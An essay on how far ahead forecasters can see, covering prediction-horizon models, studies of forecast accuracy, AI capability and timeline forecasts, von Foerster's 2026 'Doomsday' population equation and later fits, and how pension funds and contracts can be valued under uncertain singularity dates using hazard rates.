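The forecaster in the example without a singularity has the shorter horizon for nearly all of the thirty years, so a short horizon is not evidence that a singularity is near.

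The model also conflicts with the science-fiction writers' experience. At the start, the forecaster can see as far as year 10. A decade later, she can see only 4.0 years ahead, but that takes her to year 14, which she couldn't see before. As long as C is fixed and she knows how the rate will change, the furthest date she can see always moves forward, so acceleration alone can't hide a date she could once see. The writers who gave up on distant empires must have changed their minds about how fast things would change, which means they had never really been able to see that far.

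A shorter prediction horizon does not affect every plan at once. In the first example, a café that recovers the cost of a refit in eighteen months could carry on as usual for about eighteen years. Armies would have trouble much sooner. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, note that a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades from concept to first use, and the science behind it often takes another ten years or more. Faster change elsewhere doesn't necessarily make a tank quicker to develop. If the horizon is four years and the programme takes twenty, the army has to commit money to a tank without knowing what the tank will face.

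### Where the model fails

The model's answer can depend on the unit used to measure change. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The number added each year also doubles every two years, but the number of doublings per year stays at one half. If a forecaster's error grows a little with each added transistor, her horizon shrinks, but if it grows a little with each doubling, her horizon stays the same for as long as the trend lasts. So exponential progress doesn't necessarily shorten the horizon. The five-year example holds only if surprises arrive at an exponentially growing rate.

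Some technologies change a great deal, but regularly enough to be predictable. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this on the costs of 53 technologies. They made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available by then, and compared them with what happened. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Since 1980 the cost had fallen by an average of about 10 per cent a year, which gave forecasters a trend to extend. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5 per cent. The price of coal had moved only by a factor of about three in 150 years, but it had no long-term trend to extend.

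Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's cost as changing each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts further ahead are less certain, even if the forecaster knows the underlying trend perfectly. They also found several cases where a trend broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

Random shocks partly cancel out, so the typical error grows more slowly than the number of shocks. If the shocks are independent and equally large on average, a four-year forecast has twice the typical error of a one-year forecast. The equation for h still works if r and C measure variance, the square of the typical error. Doubling the size of the yearly shocks then cuts the horizon to a quarter of its length.

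The model also assumes that C stays constant, although forecasters may get better data and tools. In the example where the rate of change doubles every five years, the horizon would stay at ten years if C also doubled every five years. Whether C could realistically grow that fast depends on how errors grow.

### The comparison with chaos

Weather forecasts fail with distance because the weather is chaotic, so small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If δ is the initial error, Δ is the largest error the forecaster can accept and λ is the rate at which errors grow, her horizon is

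h = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

Chaos limits how far ahead we can forecast the weather, but it doesn't by itself explain why planning windows should shrink. The weather is not speeding up, so a forecaster with the same instruments can see as far ahead next year as this year, apart from variation between seasons and weather patterns. The latest date she can forecast moves forward as time passes.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a similar unpredictability in an 1873 essay quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* He wrote of "singular points", where an influence too small to measure determines a large result. One of his examples is a rock that frost has loosened and left balanced on a mountainside. It could stay there for a century before a gust of wind determines which way it rolls. Maxwell's sense of "singular" involves neither acceleration nor superintelligence.

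Chaos does help to explain the fixed amount C, though. If faster technology makes errors grow faster, λ changes over time and the horizon is the solution to

∫ λ(s) ds = ln(Δ/δ), with s running from t to t + h

This is the earlier equation with ln(Δ/δ) in place of C, and it shows why C is hard to increase. Suppose an error in an economic forecast will double five times over the next ten years, and the rate of error growth doubles every five years. An error in a ten-year forecast made a decade from now will then double twenty times. To keep a ten-year horizon, the forecaster will need starting measurements about 33,000 times more accurate to offset the fifteen extra doublings.

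*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) also says that predicting further ahead often requires exponentially more measurements. It adds that the existence of such limits is no reason to think people are already close to them, so a more capable forecaster might still predict further ahead than people do. It is much less clear what λ would be for a society, or whether faster technology raises it. The comparison with chaos explains how horizons could shrink, but evidence that they do has to come from the record of real forecasts.

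### How accuracy falls with distance

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected thousands of forecasts from experts on politics and economics and published the results in 2005. He later wrote that the accuracy of expert predictions "declined toward chance five years out". The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded from his work that long-term political forecasting is impossible.

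In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) found that accuracy had fallen less than he expected from the claim. According to notes the funder published with the review, experts' forecasts one or two years ahead accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 13 per cent for forecasts that mostly looked three to five years ahead. Even the shorter-range forecasts were not very accurate, so the experts had little accuracy to lose.

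The same notes describe a later tournament, the Good Judgment Project, in which most questions closed within six months. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly as well as chance. The most accurate participants, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, did much better than chance that far ahead, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. So two people can have different prediction horizons for the same question.

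Tetlock had also asked some experts in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the forecasts of which states would openly acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. They also noted that, contrary to a common reading, the 2005 results contained no direct evidence about whether forecasting more than five years ahead was futile.

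*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Nuclear specialists scored 0.98 at five years and 0.97 at twenty-five, while other forecasters fell from 0.93 to 0.89 on the same questions. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no clear advantage. The researchers adopted a commentator's explanation, "causal regularity". To build a bomb, a state needs certain materials and skills and leaders who want one, so a specialist can check for the same few conditions everywhere, whereas borders change for many local reasons.

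These results show that forecasting 25 years ahead is possible, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, so their study can't show how far ahead anybody can see when technology is changing quickly. They also had only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and no more than three states openly acquired nuclear weapons. The specialists had, on average, given Iran a 52 per cent chance of doing so within 25 years. The researchers thought the specialists' advantage would have survived if Iran had acquired the bomb, but not if a series of Arab states had then done the same.

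Technology forecasts seem to become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Kott and Perconti report a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14 per cent of longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though they were allowed larger errors. A forecast counted as successful if the predicted date was wrong by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a twenty-year forecast could be six years out, whereas a five-year forecast had to be right to within eighteen months.

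Another study that Kott and Perconti cite suggests that faster change does not always make a field harder to predict. It checked forecasts made in 1967 about the year 2000 and judged about 80 per cent of those on computers and communication correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Computing was changing faster than almost anything else, so on the simplest version of the model it should have been among the hardest fields to predict. The forecasts probably did well because trends in computing were unusually regular.

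Kott and Perconti studied 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their overall accuracy as quite high. Both worked at the US Army's research laboratory, and their judges were ten senior Army scientists. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' qualifications, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". Muehlhauser found that this study and others like it shared several weaknesses. One was that they gave no good way to tell how hard the forecasts had been, which matters because a forecaster can score well by predicting only what is obvious.

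These studies support the claim that forecasts become less accurate further into the future, at a rate that depends heavily on the question. They do not show that forecasting horizons have become shorter over time. Testing that would require comparing equally difficult questions from different decades, which none of them does.

### Predictable capabilities and unpredictable consequences

Some recent forecasts about AI have gone out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, opened on 20 April 2026, in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. Task length is measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median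 forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had expected an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, and about five-sixths of that increase had appeared within eighteen days. The median forecast could still prove correct if no later model did much better, and these results jump whenever METR adds a strong new model. But anyone who had planned around steady progress over the year would have had to revise the plan by mid-May.

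Other measures have been steadier. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, was 14 points a year. Extending the trend in 2025 would therefore have given a good forecast, but doing so in early 2024 would have given one that was far too low, because Epoch found that progress after April 2024 was about 90 per cent faster than before. The older trend implied a rise of about 16 points over the next two years, but the score rose by about 30.

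The index has recently moved at a constant rate on its own scale, so the model would imply a constant prediction horizon if index points were the right unit of change. But a planner needs to know how a 15-point rise will affect wages, prices or the value of a company, and the index doesn't measure that. The same increase might make a tool slightly more convenient or let a firm stop hiring for a whole kind of job.

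Experts disagree about this step even when they have the same measurements. In a small survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, METR (2025) asked what would follow if AI systems could automate AI research. It describes significant disagreement over what measurements of that ability imply, with some people expecting an economic transformation and others sceptical of so large an effect. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

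In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts gave, on average, a 35 per cent chance that AI's effect on society by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, a 24 per cent chance that it would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. They gave the remaining 30 per cent to smaller effects. A pension fund would need very different plans for these cases.

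Forecasts can also err in opposite directions about AI's capabilities and their consequences. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed predictions for 2025. Scores on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, had risen faster than the combined forecast, while the importance the public attached to AI had risen more slowly than predicted. A company that correctly expected rapid progress in AI might still have overestimated how soon its customers would care.

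## The dates that have been given, and what they date

Since the 1960s, forecasters have given many dates for the Singularity or something close to it. A pension fund that wanted to use one would have to know what is supposed to happen on that date. Some dates are for a machine with certain abilities, and others are for a change in economic growth. The most exact one comes from an equation for world population and marks the moment when the equation stops giving a finite answer.

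### Friday 13 November 2026

Three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois produced that equation. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the growth rate of a population, which is its birth rate minus its death rate. In most species, crowding lowers this rate because animals compete for food, so the population eventually levels off. Von Foerster and his co-authors supposed that people are different because they can communicate. A larger population can form larger and more effective coalitions against nature, so its growth rate should rise with its size. If N is the population, this gives

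dN/dt = a₀ × N^(1 + 1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants. If k is close to 1, the number of people added each year is roughly proportional to the square of the population. Feedback that strong produces a finite-time singularity, and the solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and chose the values that fitted best. These were K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, give or take 0.14 × 10¹¹; k = 0.990, give or take 0.009; and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The fitted equation is therefore

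N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In 1960, 66.87 years remained. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 64.1, so the formula gives a population of 2.79 billion. The actual figure was about 3 billion, so the formula was about 7 per cent too low, which was also about its typical error across the 24 estimates.

The date looks more precise than the calculation behind it. The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but a figure rounded to two decimal places covers nearly four days. The specific day was chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday, according to *Bilim insanlarının 66 yıl önceki tahmini tutarsa 12 gün sonra kıyamet kopacak* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. With its margin of 5.5 years either way, the estimate runs from 2021 to 2032.

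Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that, with the evidence of their own time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins measure how tightly the data fix t₀ if the population keeps following the curve. They leave out the chance that it won't, so their narrowing doesn't show that the forecast was getting closer to the truth.

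The paper described t₀ as the date on which "the clever population annihilates itself". Science News soon repeated the joke as news, under the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

### How the population left the curve

For about thirty years, the population was larger than the formula predicted. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which the population reached each new billion, so the comparison is easy to make. Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026) quotes a US Census Bureau projection for 2026.

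| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual or projected (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6 |
| July 2026 | about 475 | 8.2 |

Accounts of when the formula failed differ by more than twenty years. Sandberg's survey puts the failure at 1970, whereas IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts it at about 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, describes the population as ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the formula's date.

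These accounts are consistent if the growth rate and the total population are considered separately. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula implies a growth rate of k/(t₀ − t), which is 1.7 per cent for 1968 and 2.9 per cent for 1993. Growth therefore stopped following the formula around 1970. The actual population was already above the formula's total by then, and the formula's total did not catch up until about 1993. Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the formula still worked for two decades after growth had stopped accelerating.

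Demographers now expect the world population to peak and then decline. The Census Bureau puts the peak at 10.6 billion in 2092. The United Nations puts it at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

### Later fits

Johansen and Sornette, working forty years after von Foerster, fitted curves of the same family to population figures up to 1998. When they estimated the date from the data, the simplest curve became infinite in 2078. They then added oscillations that get faster as the date approaches, to account for the ups and downs around the trend. This gave 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and world economic output.

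The two dates for population are 26 years apart, so the choice of curve mattered more than the stated margin of error. Johansen and Sornette knew that the data did not determine the date precisely. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and the curve captured the acceleration with each date. Later dates fitted the recent figures better and the early figures worse.

To explain why population growth had been slowing since 1970, they suggested that the transition had already begun and that the limits of a finite world were smoothing out the spike that the mathematics predicted. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If faster and slower growth both count as signs of an approaching singularity, the growth rate can't show whether 2052 is the right date.

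Roodman used world output rather than population, because he thought it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His figures run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He also added random shocks, partly in the hope that infinite output would be possible but not inevitable. In the fitted model, infinite output was still almost inevitable. Starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

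That range covers the randomness of history and the difficulty of estimating the model's constants, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong form, which Roodman acknowledges in a note. When he ran the model forward from 10,000 BCE, the median year of explosion was 1527. In one of the alternative histories he plotted, output exploded before 3000 BCE, while in others it hadn't exploded by 5000 CE.

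He also tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and comparing its projection with what came next. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the projections, so the model did not predict the industrial revolution. The last four figures, all since 1990, were low relative to the projections. Recent growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record suggests, which weakens the case for a date that depends on growth speeding up.

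Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026) also gives a median year of 2047, though he does not offer it as a date to plan around. He contrasts the fit with what he calls a reasonable "inside view", in which economic growth settles at 2.5 per cent a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. He uses the long historical record to challenge that view and concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest.

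A curve that never becomes infinite can also fit the historical record. Hanson (2000) combined three periods of exponential growth, each faster than the last, and matched the data with an average error of less than 2 per cent. He thought a further, faster period might follow, but called it unreasonable to expect an infinite series of them.

### What an infinity in an equation marks

The date of an infinity can come entirely from a simplification in the mathematics. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, people invest enough to increase each of the four inputs by the amount of output. After one generation there are two units of each. Doubling the labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is 4. Adding 4 to each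 input makes 6, and output is 6 × 6 = 36. A generation later, each input is 42 and output is 1,764.

Growth gets faster every time, but output is finite in every generation, however long the process runs. Now suppose that investment happens continuously instead of once a generation. If x is the amount of each input, the rule becomes dx/dt = x², and its solution is

x = 1 / (1 − t)

The continuous version becomes infinite after exactly one generation, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2. It assumes that all output turns at once into new factories and inventions, which immediately produce more output. Real inventions take time to spread, and any delay of this kind removes the infinity, although output may still become enormous.

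Adding a factor the model leaves out can change the outcome completely. When Roodman included natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output grew faster and faster and then collapsed. We therefore cannot tell from a history of acceleration whether further acceleration or collapse would follow.

The population formula also fails when applied to the past. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, and they treated this as a joke. The infinite population it gives for 2026 is no better as evidence of an event.

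A planner can still use t₀ as a latest date. The population can't be infinite, so it must stop following the equation before t₀. It may do so much earlier, as it did here. The equation also doesn't show what will cause the change. Johansen and Sornette expect an abrupt change of regime, but families having fewer children was enough to end the acceleration in population.

None of these equations has a variable for artificial intelligence. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion, but he reached that view separately from the fit. Treating 2047 as a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive therefore adds an assumption to the model.

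### Dates for machine intelligence

Other forecasters have predicted when the machine itself will arrive. In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range that has not yet ended.

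The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil is known for two dates. He expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning it could pass for a person in conversation. His date for the Singularity is 2045, when he expects machine intelligence to exceed all human intelligence many times over. The dates are for different events, so the sixteen years between them are not a margin of error. A company that provides telephone customer service might care mainly about the first date, while somebody deciding whether to save for retirement in 2060 might care more about the second.

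*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 give a date for AI with roughly human abilities. It classes 62 of these as expert and 33 as non-expert. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year: the middle of a range, the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median if several experts had answered. If a forecaster had dated only a less capable AI or a superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

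Experts' predicted dates for AI were often fifty years apart. About 34 per cent of expert predictions and 39 per cent of non-expert ones put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The fifteen predictions that had already failed were spread in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage. They had expected this, because people become good at judgements when they quickly learn whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years doesn't get that quick feedback.

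They also tested a popular suspicion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate how long the forecaster was likely to live for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the suspicion.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, partly because there were only fifteen of them. A prediction could also have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which favours short-range forecasts. Some of the spread in dates comes from combining predictions of different events. Under Armstrong's rules, Vinge's range would become 2017, a year Vinge never singled out, and would count as a date for human-level AI although Vinge was dating something more capable. Armstrong thought such cases roughly balanced out, since about as many forecasters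 had dated something less capable than human-level AI as had dated a superintelligence. That balance would protect the average from bias, but combining the events would still make the experts seem to disagree more about timing than they did.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between progress that comes from steady work and progress that needs a new idea. People can estimate fairly well how long steady work will take, as builders do with a wall, but mathematicians rarely say when somebody will prove a famous conjecture. A forecast that extends a trend in computing power therefore also needs an argument that no new idea is required, and many of the forecasts in the database gave none.

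### What current forecasts date

Few recent forecasts use the word "singularity". The most detailed come from the AI Futures Project, which gives separate dates for three kinds of machine. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A "top-expert-dominating AI", the project's definition of AGI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project treats the third kind, superintelligence, as a later step.

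In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They also moved their medians for the top-expert-dominating AI earlier by about a year and a half. In August, the AI Futures Project moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

The August update includes a simple version of the calculation. "Coding uplift" is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, so an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. If the uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, the time until it reaches the level of an automated coder is

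months = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is the uplift today and U is the uplift that an automated coder would bring. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The ratio is 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. Surveys of Anthropic staff, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027. A study by METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 would postpone the date to the spring of 2030. Each of these alternative dates comes from changing only one of the three inputs.

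The AI Futures Project also extrapolates from the length of the tasks that AI can complete and from the revenue of AI companies. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They tried not to look at the results first, but they acknowledge that they may still have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

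The table lists these forecasts with others made in 2026. Its last column shows the time by which each forecaster gives the event at least an even chance of happening.

| Event | Forecaster | Forecast made | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Automated coder | Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Before January 2030 |
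| AGI, on a definition that includes robotics | Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | February 2026 | 2033 |
| AI affects society at least as much as electricity did | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | Before 2040 |
| AI affects society at least as much as agriculture did | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Spring 2026 | After 2040 |
| World output becomes infinite in a fitted equation | Roodman | 2026 | 2047 |

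Halstead's entry comes from a probability rather than a median. He lowered the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent because he thought it was too confident. The Forecasting Research Institute's entries are sums of its experts' average probabilities for 2040. The totals are 70 per cent for an effect at least as large as electricity's and 35 per cent for one at least as large as agriculture's.

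Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree about when the same event will happen, and their medians are two years apart. The two dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts differ only because they are for different events, since the same people gave both dates at the same time in answer to the same question. Kokotajlo's 2028 and Metaculus's 2033 come from different forecasters and are also for different events. A person could expect an automated coder in 2028 and think robots would take until 2033 without contradicting either forecast.

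A forecaster can also change their mind about what an event requires, even if the event stays the same. Kokotajlo moved his date in April partly because he thought progress was faster, and he cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI can complete from 5.5 months to 4. But he also lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would have to manage, from three years of human work to one, because a recent model had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, a threefold reduction saves a little over six months, so about a third of his eighteen-month shift could have come from the lower requirement.

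Medians have also moved later. In 2025, Lifland's median was 2030 for a machine slightly more capable than the automated coder. By the beginning of 2026, his median for the automated coder, the easier of the two, was early 2032, and in April he moved it earlier, to mid-2030. The Metaculus median for AGI also moved later, by two years, in the year to February 2026. Readers should hope to see movement in both directions, because a forecaster who already knew that she would move her date a year earlier next spring would have no reason to wait.

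These dates also don't fit the old complaint that AI is always about twenty years away. In 2026, the forecasts for an automated coder were two to four years ahead, and the Metaculus forecast for AGI was seven years ahead. They may still be wrong, but the habit Armstrong and Sotala found, of predicting AI about twenty years ahead, can't explain them.

### Dates that depend on what people do

The subtitle of the 1960 paper forecast that the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" for two thousand years. Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted people to prevent this, and proposed a control mechanism, the "peoplo-stat", to cut the birth rate by about half and bring the average family down to just over two children. No such mechanism exists for the world as a whole, but IBTimes UK reports that the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, and dpa-AFX puts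 the average number of children per woman at about 2.2. Whether or not the paper contributed to this decline, the date it gave depended on how many children people chose to have.

Forecasts about AI have a similar condition, which forecasters don't always state. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters assumed they didn't. It has since decided that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasts are clearer as a result, but a pension fund can't read them as the dates on which the organisation expects these machines to appear. To work out those dates, the fund would need its own estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

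In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their own training over safety concerns. A pause of a few weeks at one company has little effect on a date several years away, and may have none if a competitor continues, because the date is for the first automated coder from any company. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down, which he thought might gain an extra year or two. That delay would move Kokotajlo's median to somewhere between mid-2029 and mid-2030, a change about as large as his disagreement with Lifland.

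## A fixed date or a range of probabilities: pensions, loans and savings

The easiest way to use a forecast in a plan is to treat its median date as certain. Suppose a couple aged 50 have £300,000 and a forecast whose median puts the Singularity fifteen years away. They assume that money will be useless afterwards, so they spend £20,000 a year, which would use up their savings in fifteen years if we ignore interest. But half the probability lies after the median, so by their own forecast they have a 50 per cent chance of running out of money at 65 before the Singularity has happened.

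A mean date is no safer, and it may not exist. A forecaster who sees a 10 per cent chance that the Singularity never happens can't calculate a mean, because that case has no date to include. She can still give a median. Where both exist, they may be far apart, because a few very late dates raise the mean without moving the median.

A fixed date also creates an abrupt cutoff in value. A bank that assumed all repayments would stop in year 15 would treat money due in year 14 as perfectly safe and money due in year 16 as worthless, though hardly any forecasts support so sharp a difference.

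### A chance for every year

The alternative is to give each year its own chance. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is 10 per cent every year, there is a 90 per cent chance of no Singularity after one year, 81 per cent after two and about 35 per cent after ten. When a constant hazard h applies continuously, the chance that the Singularity has not arrived by time t is

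S(t) = e^(−ht)

The mean wait is 1/h years, and the median is about 0.69 times the mean.

Economists worked out how to plan under a hazard by thinking about death. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied how a person should spread spending over a life of unknown length. Aase (2012) counts him among the first to bring an uncertain lifetime into the theory of the consumer. In Yaari's model, the person weights the enjoyment of spending at each future date by the chance of being alive to have it:

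expected lifetime utility = ∫ S(t) × e^(−ρt) × u(c(t)) dt

Here c(t) is spending at time t, u is the enjoyment it brings, and ρ is the rate at which the person discounts later enjoyment out of impatience. If the hazard of death is constant, S(t) is e^(−ht), and the two exponentials combine into e^(−(ρ+h)t), so the hazard adds to the discount rate. Someone with an impatience of 2 per cent and a constant 3 per cent hazard discounts the future at the same rate as an immortal with an impatience of 5 per cent. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* leaves out impatience, so the only reason to discount later enjoyment is the chance of dying before it comes.

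The same algebra applies to any event after which payments are worth nothing. A fund that would otherwise discount at 5 per cent should discount at 8 per cent if it estimates a constant 3 per cent hazard of such an event.

Under a constant hazard, however, the expected wait does not get shorter as time passes, as it would with a fixed date. If the mean wait is fifteen years at the start, it is still fifteen after five years without the event. A constant hazard therefore suits an event that could happen at any time, such as a large meteorite strike, better than one that people are working towards.

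The human risk of death rises with age. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, gives an example in which a 65-year-old's hazard of death is about 0.8 per cent a year and grows by about 11 per cent a year, leaving a 5 per cent chance of living to 100. A forecaster who thinks that AI research is getting steadily closer to superintelligence should also use a rising hazard, which would add little to the discount rate for the next few years and more for later ones.

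Uncertainty about the hazard itself, by contrast, raises the chance of a long period without a Singularity. Suppose a fund thinks it equally likely that the hazard is 10 per cent a year and that it is zero. The chance of no Singularity within thirty years is 5 per cent in the first case and 100 per cent in the second, so the fund should average these and use about 52 per cent. If it used the average hazard of 5 per cent a year instead, it would get only 22 per cent. Each uneventful year also makes a hazard of zero more likely. After ten of them, the fund's estimate of the hazard for the following year should have fallen from 5 per cent to about 2.7 per cent.

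### Thirty years of payments

Consider a contract that pays £100 a year for thirty years in a steady stream. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, applied continuously, payments that last T years have a present value of

100 × (1 − e^(−0.05T)) / 0.05

With a constant hazard, h is added to the 0.05 in both places and T is 30. If the mean wait is fifteen years, h is 1/15, or 6.67 per cent, and the combined rate is 11.67 per cent. The table assumes for now that the Singularity ends the payments. Differences of £1 in the totals are due to rounding.

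| Assumption | Value of years 0–15 | Value of years 15–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Singularity | £1,055 | £498 | £1,554 |
| Singularity for certain at year 15 | £1,055 | £0 | £1,055 |
| Constant hazard, mean of 15 years | £708 | £123 | £831 |
| Constant hazard, median of 15 years | £794 | £188 | £981 |

Using the fixed date overvalues the contract by £224 compared with a constant hazard that has the same mean, because the holder loses more from an early arrival than she gains from an equally late one. If the Singularity comes in year 10 instead of year 15, she loses payments worth £268 today, but if it comes in year 20, she gains payments worth only £209, because she has to wait longer for them. The contract also ends in year 30, so she gains nothing more if the Singularity comes after that.

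Using the fixed date also means valuing the last fifteen years at zero, although they account for £123 of the £831. An investor who believed in the fixed date would pay too much for the whole contract and then give away its second half.

Most published forecasts are medians, so the table's last row may be the more useful comparison. A constant hazard with a median of fifteen years has a mean of nearly 22 years. The value based on a fixed date is then only £74 too high in total, but it leaves out £188 of value in the later years.

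### What a pension fund has to hold

The £831 figure is an average over many possible arrival dates, only one of which will happen. If a pension fund owes these payments, sets aside £831 and earns 5 per cent on it, the money lasts about 10.7 years. Under the same constant hazard, there is a 49 per cent chance that the Singularity will not have arrived by then and the fund will still owe £100 a year. Setting aside £1,055 reduces the chance of running out to 37 per cent, and only the full £1,554 covers every case.

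Funds can plan around average lifetimes because their members die at different times, so money left by those who die early supports those who live long. Aase includes the benefits of this pooling in the saver's budget. But a Singularity would affect every member at once, so even a fund with many members could not use money left by those affected early to support those affected later.

The actuarial profession has begun to write about AI. The Society of Actuaries' *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Retirement Professionals and Retirees* (2026) collects four essays, largely about AI as a tool for giving advice, predicting lifespans and handling families' complicated finances. The Society's call for essays suggested more than twenty questions, on topics from fraud to writing prompts, but none was about whether people will still need retirement savings.

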